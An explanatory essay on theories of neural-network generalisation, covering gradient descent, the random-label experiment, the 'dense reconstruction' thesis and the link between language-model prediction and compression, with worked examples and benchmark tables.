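# Dense reconstruction and compression as explanations of how machine-learning models generalise

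## What generalisation is and why it needs explaining

In machine learning, generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. A program trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises if it also labels new photographs correctly. Almost everything people want from a trained model depends on this, since a model that could only reproduce its training examples would be no more useful than a stored copy of them. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's language models and image generators, generalise remarkably well, and researchers still disagree about why. One family of explanations attributes this to the training goal, which for most large models is to reproduce pieces of real data.

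### A network as an adjustable function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. For an image classifier, the input is the colour values of the pixels and the output is a probability for each possible label. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by parameters, also called weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. A small image classifier has one or two million parameters. Changing them changes the function, so learning amounts to a search for good parameters (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

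Training searches for parameter values that reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. The standard method is gradient descent. For example, suppose a model with one parameter w predicts y = w·x, and its only training example is x = 2 with y = 6. If the loss is the squared error, w = 1 gives an output of 2 and a loss of (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so a slightly larger w would reduce the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w. This gives w = 1.8, an output of 3.6 and a loss of 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Real training updates every parameter at once, using a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent.

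A low loss on the training examples does not by itself show that a model will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore train the model by gradient descent on one part of their data, the training set, and hold out the rest as a test set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, has 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The goal is a low true risk, which is the probability that the model mislabels a new example drawn at random from the source, or distribution, of the data. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing the full distribution, so researchers estimate it with the error rate on the test set. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error. A model with no training errors and 14% test errors has a gap of about 14 percentage points.

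### Cross-entropy loss

Language models predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, and their loss is the cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each position, look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came, take minus the natural logarithm, and average:

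$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In a made-up example where each word is one token, a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The three terms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 1.54. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.4 would score 1.30, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave "chocolate" only 0.001 would score 3.30, because the logarithm makes confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

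The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, about 4.6 for the first model, which means that its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 4.6 words. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, about 2.2 per word here. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses bits because the loss is then also the length of the shortest code for the text under the model's predictions, which ties prediction to compression.

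Cross-entropy on text a model has never trained on directly measures generalisation, and the leading laboratories treat it as such. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common measure for AI developers and released OpenAI's own record of it, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Although one company's code is a narrow sample of the world's text, the models are getting better at predicting material they did not train on, and they are improving faster than before.

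### Two kinds of generalisation

"New cases" can mean two different things. Sterkenburg and colleagues borrow a textbook example in which someone has tried some mangoes from the Groningen market and wants to predict whether another will taste good from its colour (dark green to dark brown) and softness (rock hard to mushy). Suppose this person learns the rule that green mangoes taste bad.

Next Saturday the same stall has more mangoes of the same sort. If the rule works on them, it has generalised in-distribution, which means it works on new cases from the same source as the training data. If the stallholder then switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, the new mangoes are out-of-distribution because they come from a different source. The rule will reject all the good ones, even though it worked every earlier Saturday.

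The mango buyer could not have learned this from the original fruit. As long as greenness and unripeness go together, the rules "avoid green mangoes" and "avoid unripe mangoes" give the same answers, so they get the same training loss and test score. Only mangoes from a different source can distinguish the two rules. Evidence of in-distribution generalisation, however strong, is therefore not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. A rule that works on one new source may also be mediocre on the old one. The classical mathematical guarantees all concern the in-distribution case, because they assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

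The OoDBench+ framework, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reviews, distinguishes two ways in which sources can differ. In a diversity shift, the test inputs lie in a region that the training data never covered, but the process behind them stays the same. An example would be mangoes softer than any the buyer has tried. In a correlation shift, an association that held by accident in the training data weakens or reverses, as happened with greenness in the new variety.

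### How engineers train a language model

Language models are trained in several stages. The first, pretraining, starts from random parameters and runs through an enormous body of text. At each position, the model predicts the next token, the training program computes the cross-entropy, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the true text more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

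Post-training then makes the model useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of example answers. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people, or a second model standing in for them, rate highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems such as sums or programming tasks, an automatic check marks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Raschka's rough summary is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

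### The random-label experiment

For decades the standard account of generalisation rested on capacity, which is roughly the number of different patterns a family of models can fit. Suppose we chart mangoes by colour and softness and use a straight line to separate the good ones from the bad. Straight lines have little capacity. For three mangoes that are not all on one line, some straight line will match any labelling, but for four there is always a labelling that no straight line can match. So if a single line correctly separates five hundred mangoes, that is surprising, and the best explanation is that the line reflects a real pattern. A curve flexible enough to weave around every point would have separated them even if there were no pattern. Statistical learning theory turns this intuition into a theorem. A family of models is guaranteed a small generalisation gap for every possible source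 of data if and only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

Neural networks' ability to generalise seemed hard to explain, because they often have far more parameters than training examples. One possible explanation was that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved portion of the functions a network could express, so the network's effective capacity is low.

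In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The random labels then stayed fixed throughout training. Nothing about an image helps to predict its label in such a dataset, so a network can only memorise which label goes with each image. They trained the same networks on the true and the random labels, with the same optimiser and settings, and repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

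| Network and data | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

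The small Inception network, a convolutional image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters (about 33 per training image), fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better on the test images than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and it got almost 86% of the test images right. Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks could fit the labels even when random noise replaced the images.

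This defence fails because gradient descent can evidently reach functions that memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, so the effective capacity is enormous. The network, its size and the training procedure were the same in both runs, but the generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation based only on those shared factors would predict the same gap in both runs. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication, turns this into a general test by arguing that a proposed measure of generalisation cannot be a good one if it comes out the same on true and random labels.

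The perceptron, a plain network without Inception's built-in structure for images, has slightly more parameters (1,735,178) and also fits both sets of labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, it gets only 52% of the test images right. The two networks therefore differ by more than 30 percentage points in test accuracy, despite their similar size and perfect training scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisers, the usual remedies against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights or random cropping of the training images. The table gives results without them. Using both raised the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they account for little of its accuracy. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, but accuracy without them was still 59.80%, about 600 times better than chance.

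Most real datasets have some mislabelled examples, so it also matters what happens when only some labels are wrong. When the team corrupted a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. A network can apparently learn whatever pattern remains in the labels and memorise the rest.

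The theorem about capacity still holds. It gives no guarantee for models this flexible, but a model can do well without one. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that explanations based on architecture alone are too weak, and that a better explanation must include something else, such as the structure of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that the behaviour is peculiar to neural networks. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but can also bend enough to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson attributes the behaviour to the combination of a flexible model and a preference for simple solutions among those that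 fit.

I think Wilson is right that the mystery is not special to networks, but his example also shows what remains to be explained.

Wilson explicitly added a penalty on high powers to the polynomial, but the networks in the table had no such penalty. Zhang and colleagues looked for a hidden one in gradient descent. They showed that, for linear models with more parameters than examples, gradient descent starting from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. But small weights were a poor guide to generalisation. On a dataset of handwritten digits, changing how they prepared the images raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

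So capacity alone doesn't explain generalisation, because the same network can memorise or generalise depending on whether the data contain a pattern. The 2025 LessWrong post *dense reconstruction is the scaffold of machine learning* and older work on compression both attribute generalisation to learning to reconstruct data, such as the next word of a real text or the clean version of a noisy image. On this view, a model must find regularities in the data to reconstruct them well, and those regularities also hold for new cases.

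## The dense reconstruction thesis, premise by premise

The dense reconstruction thesis holds that most progress in machine learning came from one recipe. Engineers take data from the real world, break it into parts, and train a model to produce the parts and eventually the whole. According to the 2025 LessWrong post that introduced the thesis, the recipe works only if the parts increase smoothly in difficulty. The post's author is probably Uzay Girit, an MIT student whose research site, uzpg, lists two papers that the post draws on.

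The argument has four premises:

1. Most successes in machine learning came from training goals that ask a model to reconstruct real data.
2. Today's training methods can learn a reconstruction only if its signal is dense.
3. A signal becomes dense through the data's own structure, through artificial corruption that engineers can adjust, or through people who select and order the examples.
4. Human culture already arranges its knowledge from easy to hard, so the written record is dense before anyone curates it.

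If all four premises hold, language models learn well because people's writing contains the ladder the models need. The thesis leaves open what happens at the top of that ladder, where people can no longer break problems down and the models would have to do it themselves.

### What "reconstruction" and "dense" mean

A reconstruction objective starts with a piece of real data, x. The training program hides or damages part of it, which gives c(x), and the model f tries to supply the original. The loss is the distance d between the two:

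$$\text{loss} = d\big(f(c(x)),\,x\big)$$

For a photograph, c might add noise and d might be the average squared difference between pixel values. For a sentence, c cuts off everything after a certain word, and d is the cross-entropy on the next word. This approach is attractive because the data already contains the right answer, so nobody needs to write a marking scheme. An open-ended task such as "write a good short story" does need one, and such schemes tend to be expensive or easy to game.

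A signal is dense if it is informative at every level of skill. This requires both partial credit, where a slightly better output gets a slightly better score, and a difficulty ladder, a set of sub-tasks in which each is only slightly harder than those the model can already do. The post does not clearly separate these two requirements.

The one-parameter model y = w·x shows why partial credit matters. Its training example was x = 2 with y = 6, and gradient descent on a squared-error loss moved w from 1 towards 3. Suppose instead that the loss is 0 if the output is exactly 6 and 1 otherwise. The loss is 1 at w = 1 and still 1 at w = 1.01. The slope is zero, so gradient descent leaves w at 1.

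Practising each step separately matters when a task has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each one right half the time, and only the final answer earns credit. The model then succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If it gets each step right a tenth of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts and in practice will have no successes to learn from. If it practised each step separately with that same skill, it would succeed at each step once in ten attempts.

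Both words have other meanings in neighbouring fields. In computer vision, reconstruction means recovering the shape of a scene from photographs, and it is dense if it covers every pixel. A Carnegie Mellon University project page describes one such method, which maps each pixel of an image to a point in space. The lecture slides in Georgia Tech's *Geometry in the Deep Learning Era* contrast this with sparse matching, which finds only a few recognisable points that two photographs share. "Dense" there describes how much of the picture the output covers, not how difficulty rises during training. In a densely connected network, "dense" means that each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it, and such a network can train on a sparse signal as easily as any other.

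### Four test cases

Next-token prediction fits the definitions best because the hidden piece is a real word, cross-entropy gives partial credit, and text contains both easy predictions (the "of" in "because of the rain") and very hard ones (the last line of a proof).

Labelled classification is less clearly reconstruction, because the word "frog" is not in a photograph of a frog until a person adds it as a label. Under the thesis, classification still counts because the model reproduces a labelled dataset. One defence is to treat the photograph and its label as a single piece of data with the label hidden. But then every task with known answers qualifies, and "reconstruction" means little more than supervised learning. Density is easier to establish. If a network raises the probability of "frog" from 0.1 to 0.2, its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, even if its top guess is still "cat".

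Contrastive learning fits the definition even less well. Typically, a network receives two crops of one photograph along with crops of other photographs, and training pushes it to give the matching pair similar outputs. Each output is a list of numbers that describes a crop. The network never has to redraw anything, so this is not reconstruction under the strict definition, although the post lists it among its successes. In *Just Ask for Generalization*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang (2021) treated learning without labels, which includes contrastive learning, as supervised learning on another task, with about as little noise in its gradients. He judged both contrastive methods and ordinary likelihood training useful for generalisation. Perhaps the important thing is that every example has a clear target, whether or not that target is a piece of the data.

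The thesis combines reconstruction with a dense signal, but a task can have the first without the second. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Suppose a model must restore a damaged photograph and scores a point only if every number is right. A model that gets one number wrong then scores zero, the same as a model that outputs random noise. The signal is therefore sparse, and the author lists this task among those that are much harder to learn.

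### How well the premises hold

The evidence for the first premise is historical. Labelled classification, contrastive learning, autoencoders (networks that compress an input into a short code and then rebuild it), image generators and language models each turned a new supply of data into a training objective with known answers. But each advance also used more computing power, as the author acknowledges, so the history alone cannot show how much of each advance came from the objective. A list of successes also leaves out reconstruction objectives that failed. The premise is plausible for pretraining, where the largest models spend most of their training on reconstruction, but the post contains no systematic count.

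The reason behind the second premise is that training methods search poorly. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, the forum writer kh makes a related claim, with roughly 95% confidence, that local methods such as gradient descent do not find the best possible weights. If runs from different random starts reach similar losses, kh attributes that to statistical averaging rather than to each run finding the optimum.

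A ladder from easy ideas to hard ones helps when search is poor, but it may not be necessary. In the random-label experiment, Zhang and colleagues' networks perfectly learned 50,000 arbitrary labels from a dataset with no such ladder. Cross-entropy gave partial credit on each image, and the network could learn each label more or less independently of the others. So partial credit seems to be enough when a task splits into many independent pieces. The case for a ladder is stronger when the pieces depend on one another, as in a ten-step calculation where step seven makes no sense without step six.

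For the third premise, the author gives examples of each source of density. Language may divide naturally into skills of graded difficulty, an idea from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which Girit co-wrote with Michaud, Liu and Tegmark in 2023. Image generators train on pictures with varying amounts of noise. Programmers can similarly delete a single function from a working program, then a whole module, then half the code, and ask a model to repair it. *Breakpoint*, which Girit also co-wrote, generates software tasks of adjustable difficulty in a similar way, according to uzpg. Companies such as Mercor and Scale pay people to produce and select training examples. The stages of training also build on one another, because reinforcement learning can begin from what a base model has already learned.

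The software example again shows how broadly the word "reconstruction" can be applied. If automatic tests grade the repair, the model can pass with code that looks nothing like the code that was deleted. The original program still guarantees that a solution exists, and the engineer still controls the difficulty, but the score no longer measures similarity to real data.

According to the fourth premise, nobody had to build a ladder for language models by hand because human writing already forms one. Scientists extend earlier work and must write so that their contemporaries can follow, so each result tends to be a short step from something already in print. Schoolbooks, forum answers and research papers together cover a vast range of difficulty. But pretraining does not present this material in order. A random batch may put a nursery rhyme next to a paper on number theory. For the ladder to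 help, a model must learn the easy material first and get little from the hard material until it is ready, whatever order the texts arrive in. The written record also has gaps, because a mathematical paper usually gives specialists the main ideas and leaves them to fill in the steps between.

### The admitted exceptions

The author accepts one clear exception, self-play in games such as chess and Go. A program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises with its skill, and each game gives it evidence about which decisions helped. Training on human games can even hinder it. Self-play is therefore dense but reconstructs nothing. This counts against any claim that reconstruction is necessary, but supports the claim that a ladder of rising difficulty is necessary.

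Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a harder case for the thesis, because the model is rewarded for a correct final answer and has no text to reproduce. The author replies that this training mostly amplifies patterns the base model had already learned by imitating people, and so counts as dense reconstruction "in a looser sense". Researchers dispute whether amplification is all that happens. Even if it is, the reply shows only that reinforcement learning depends on earlier reconstruction, not that it is itself a kind of reconstruction.

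The post also gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its estimate. This problem looked even further out of reach because it offers no reconstruction signal at all. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each deduction. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are both correct.

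The proof does not refute the thesis. The author had written only that such problems seem harder, and the claim was about what models can learn from a signal, whereas Claude had already learned from an enormous body of human text. The way the proof was found may even fit the thesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge, by his own account, started in an easier mathematical setting and steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist's account of months of repeated work under expert guidance.

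Smaller results also came before the November proof. In August, by Anthropic's account, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found another new result. In October, an AI proved a weaker version; *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers that proof. These results could be intermediate steps, but the order of the dates does not establish that the November proof built on either of them. The account that Torres cites contrasts Alpöge's long effort with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody laid out intermediate steps for those. A defender of the thesis would have to say that the model had acquired the steps in training.

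### Can anything count against it?

That defence is always available, because someone can find a series of steps that led up to any success and say that a step was missing after any failure. If success is the only evidence that a signal was dense, then "models learn only from dense signals" is true by definition and explains nothing. The meaning of "reconstruction" stretches in the same way, to cover labels that people added, pairs of image crops that the model never redraws, and rewards for correct answers. Jang similarly called two grand theories of consciousness "too general" because they apply equally to sea slugs and humans. His remedy was to state how complex an environment must be before the theory applies.

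The best reply is to measure density before training. An experimenter can have the current model attempt each task a hundred times, record how often it succeeds, and repeat the measurement after some training. The tasks are dense for that model if its success rate is well above zero on many of the tasks it has not mastered. The experimenter can then build two task sets of the same size, with the same easiest and hardest tasks, but leave tasks of middle difficulty out of one set. The thesis implies that a model trained on that set will stall at the gap. Software repair tasks with an adjustable amount of code removed would suit this experiment, because the experimenter knows how much is missing before any model attempts the repair.

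This reply defends the claim about density but not the claim about reconstruction, a term that is meaningful only under the strict definition. Under that definition, contrastive learning, self-play and reinforcement learning on mathematics are exceptions. The first premise then becomes the narrower, but still interesting and falsifiable, claim that many of the largest successes came from reconstruction.

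With both terms fixed in advance, several observations would count against the thesis:

- A model with random initial weights learns a long task from an all-or-nothing score, although its starting success rate is practically zero and it has neither self-play nor easier tasks to practise on.
- Removing the middle difficulties from a task set makes no difference to what a model eventually learns, with the amount of data and computing power held constant.
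- A language model that trains only on expert writing, with the easier material stripped out, does as well across the board as one that trains on the same quantity of mixed text.
- Objectives that reproduce no data match or beat reconstruction in most domains, given the same data and computing power. This would undermine the first premise and leave the claim about density standing.
- Gradient descent repeatedly fails on reconstruction tasks that score as dense by the advance measurement. Strictly, the second premise says only that density is necessary, but the author also treats it as the condition under which learning works, and such failures would show that something else is missing.

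### A precursor that stressed diversity

Jang's essay made a related argument four years earlier. He held that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever model design, and that a model generalises in proportion to how fast engineers can feed it such data. Supervised learning is good at absorbing data quickly and reinforcement learning is bad at it, largely because its feedback is noisy. If a robot succeeds at a task about half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate after 1,000 trials is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a small improvement is barely detectable. A general-purpose robot would need such measurements across a huge range of tasks, and again after every update.

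He therefore proposed using supervised learning instead of searching directly for the best behaviour. A model would train on behaviour of every quality, with each example marked by how well it turned out, and users could then ask it for a very good one. Decision Transformer does this with records of past attempts and the rewards they earned.

Another of his examples, D-REX, comes close to the later idea of artificial corruption. It adds varying amounts of noise to a mediocre controller's actions, on the assumption that more noise makes the behaviour worse. A second model then learns to rank the results. Although the noisy examples are all worse than the controller's original behaviour, the model extrapolates from them to rank behaviour better than anything the controller could produce. The model reconstructs nothing, since it only judges which of two attempts is better.

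The two accounts make different predictions about unusual datasets. Jang's principle favours a collection of wildly varied problems, all far too hard for the model, over a finely graded course on a single topic, because the collection is more diverse. The dense reconstruction thesis implies that a model would learn almost nothing from the collection, because it has no easier problems leading up to the hard ones. *Lower Data Diversity Accelerates Training*, a study of synthetic tasks by Kotha, Girit, Kumar and colleagues listed on uzpg, provides some evidence that diversity slows training, and reports a case where memorisation serves as a pathway to generalisation. The study does not contradict Jang, since faster training on narrow data is compatible with better final results on broad data. Jang himself cites a colleague, Chelsea Finn, for the view that memorisation is the first step towards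 generalisation.

### From learning to generalising

Jang relies on what he calls "the magic of deep learning generalization" and does not try to explain it. The dense reconstruction thesis does not explain it either. Its premises concern whether gradient descent can make progress on a training task, not why a model that succeeds at the task should also do well on new cases.

Networks trained on random labels show that the gap is real. They received partial credit on every image and reproduced every training label, yet did no better than chance on the test set. A defender might fairly object that random labels are not real data, but then it is the pattern in the data, rather than the training signal, that explains generalisation. A program that only stored its training sentences would also reconstruct them perfectly, but it would be useless on new ones.

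The gap between learning and generalising narrows when a language model sees each passage only once. Every batch is then new to the model, so if its loss keeps falling from batch to batch, it is generalising in-distribution. But this doesn't explain why an adjustment that helps with one passage should also help with a different one. The adjustment must have captured something that the passages share. To get from learning to generalising, the thesis needs a further premise, that training leads a model to replace stored examples with compact rules, and that compact rules tend to hold beyond the examples they came from. Theories of compression are attempts to supply this premise.

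## Prediction as compression, and its link to ability

Theories of compression begin from the exact result that any model that assigns probabilities to what comes next can work as a file compressor, and that better predictions produce smaller compressed files. The regularity a model has found in a text can therefore be measured in bytes, as the length of the plain text minus its length as the model encodes it. Only experiments can show whether a model that compresses text better is also better at other things, such as answering questions or writing programs.

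### From probabilities to bits

Suppose that messages use four letters, and that a predictor gives *a* a probability of 1/2, *b* 1/4, and *c* and *d* 1/8 each. A sender could spend two bits on every letter, since two binary digits distinguish four cases. It is cheaper to give the likelier letters shorter code words: 0 for *a*, 10 for *b*, 110 for *c* and 111 for *d*. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. Letters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 now cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, which follows a general formula for the cost of an outcome x:

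$$\text{cost}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Information theorists call this quantity surprisal. A code based on these predictions saves space only if they are correct. If the letters occur at the predicted rates, the code uses an average of 1.75 bits per letter, instead of the 2 bits needed without a predictor. If all four letters are equally common, it uses an average of 2.25 bits, which is worse than having no predictor.

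Code words of whole bits are wasteful when a probability is close to 1. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, but no code word is shorter than one bit, so a hundred such tokens would take 100 bits instead of about 15. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by turning the entire message into a single number between 0 and 1. To encode *abc*, the coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the four letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter *a* gets the lower half, from 0 to 0.5. The coder divides that half in the same proportions, and *b* gets the part from 0.25 to 0.375. Within that part, *c* gets the interval from 0.34375 to 0.359375.

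The final interval is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities. Identifying an interval of that width takes about log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the sum of the three surprisals, and here the digits 010110 are enough. The coder rounds only once, at the end of the message, so the total length is within a couple of bits of the ideal even for a long text, according to Greene.

A language model supplies new probabilities at every step. The receiver runs an identical copy of the model, computes the same probabilities, and finds the token whose share of the interval contains the transmitted number. It then feeds that token back into the model to get the next probabilities. In the earlier example, "really", "like" and "chocolate" had probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Encoding them takes 3.32 + 1 + 2.32 = 6.64 bits, whereas the same 21 characters take 168 bits as plain text.

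Tommy He (2026) concludes in *tufazip* that next-token prediction and compression have the same objective, as long as the tokeniser stays fixed. This compression is also reconstruction in the strict sense, because the receiver recovers every character of the original. The compressed file contains only the information missing from the predictions.

### How much language models save

Ordinary compressors exploit fairly shallow patterns. The program gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence and gives common symbols shorter code words. PPM, a method from 1984, looks at the last few characters and counts which characters have followed that sequence earlier in the text. If the sequence is new, it tries shorter ones.

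To see how much more a language model can compress text, Greene combined arithmetic coding with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and compared them with gzip and a newer program, zstd. The results are in bits per byte of text, where uncompressed text scores 8. They don't include the size of the models.

| Compressor | News articles from 2026 | Papal encyclical, May 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
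|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The news articles and the encyclical appeared about a year after the Qwen3 weights were released, so the models cannot have memorised them. The largest model still compresses the news to a quarter of the size of zstd's output. James Joyce's novel has been in print since 1939 and may well have been in the training data, but it takes three times as many bits per byte as the news, presumably because Joyce invented much of its language. We would expect this pattern if the savings come from regularities that ordinary texts share.

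Some of these regularities are not specific to text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs and recordings of speech. It reduced the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla must have picked up much of the relevant structure from the earlier part of each image or recording.

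### Paying for the model

A receiver cannot decode these files without the model. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so sending it along with a compressed one-gigabyte file makes the total at least fourteen times larger than the original. If the model's size were not counted, it would be easy to cheat by using a "decoder" that contained the whole file and could reproduce it from an empty message.

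A two-part code therefore charges for both:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model and the decoding program. The second is the summed surprisal of the data under that model. If the decoder contains the data, the second term is zero but the first is as long as the data, so nothing is saved. A model that captures a rule can be much shorter than the data the rule covers, and then the total falls. The two-part code therefore precisely distinguishes storing examples from finding a rule that produces them.

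By this standard, large pretrained models compress small files very badly. When Delétang and colleagues included the weights, their large models made a gigabyte of data bigger. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes even at one byte per parameter, so Greene's one megabyte of news takes up about 4,801 bits per byte, 600 times its uncompressed size.

But the weights are a fixed size, so a complicated model shortens the total description only when there is enough data for its savings to exceed that size. The model saves 1.67 bits per byte of news compared with zstd, and its weights take 4.8 billion bits, so it breaks even after about 2.9 billion bytes of similar text. The 14-billion-parameter model predicts better, but it would need around 60 gigabytes to break even.

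This method probably counts too many bits for neural networks, because it assumes that every parameter carries a full 8 or 16 bits of useful information. A cleverer encoding of the same network might be far shorter. Another method avoids sending the weights at all.

### Learning while compressing

In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver both train the model during transmission. Greene traces the method to work by Dawid and Rissanen in 1984. It works as follows:

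1. Both sides start from the same untrained network, with the same random initial weights.
2. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the untrained network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it.
3. Both sides train their networks on that piece in exactly the same way, so their weights remain identical.
4. The sender encodes the next piece using the updated network, and they repeat the process until the data runs out.

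The total length is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + c$$

where θ with the subscript t−1 stands for the weights after training on everything before piece t, and c is the length of the training program, usually a few hundred lines. The number of parameters does not appear. What the code charges for instead is the learner's early mistakes.

A simple learner that predicts a sequence of *a*s and *b*s shows how this works. After n letters, k of which were *a*, it gives *a* a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). If the sequence is *aaaaaaaa*, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. The first letter takes 1 bit to encode, the eighth takes only 0.17, and all eight together take log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, instead of 8. The receiver works out the rule "always *a*" from the same letters, so the rule doesn't have to be sent. On a sequence with four *a*s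 and four *b*s, in any order, the same learner needs 9.3 bits, more than the 8 it would take to send the letters uncompressed.

Zhang and colleagues' random labels are a similar case. Before training on an image with a random label, a network has on average no better than a one in ten chance of predicting that label. Encoding each label therefore takes an average of at least log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and encoding all 50,000 training labels takes at least 166,000 bits, as many as without a network. Further passes through the images let the network memorise the labels and bring its training loss close to zero, but they don't shorten the code, because each label is encoded before the network first trains on it. With true labels, the network gets better at predicting the labels of new images as it trains, so later labels take fewer bits. The prequential length therefore differs between the two cases,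 even though the final training loss is the same.

If training makes a single pass through the data, the prequential length is the area under the training loss curve. Two networks that end at the same loss can have very different lengths if one learned faster. This makes the measure close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence (one of several reviewed by He), which is how efficiently a system turns experience into new abilities.

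He's own program, tufazip, applies the idea in a public contest, the Large Text Compression Benchmark. Entrants compress the same billion bytes of Wikipedia, and their score is the compressed size plus the size of the decoder and everything it needs. On 7 September 2026, tufazip took second place with 105,388,353 bytes, a little over a tenth of the original size, or about 0.84 bits per byte. It was the best entry that used only a neural network to make its predictions.

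The program combines both codes. It starts from a small Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with 34 million parameters, which He trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. These weights are included in the compressed package and make up 4% of its size. The program then copies the two trained layers into twelve separate layers, making a network of 163 million parameters that continues to learn as it processes the text. The decoder repeats the same training step by step, so the final network never has to be sent. At 16 bits per parameter, that network would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole compressed package.

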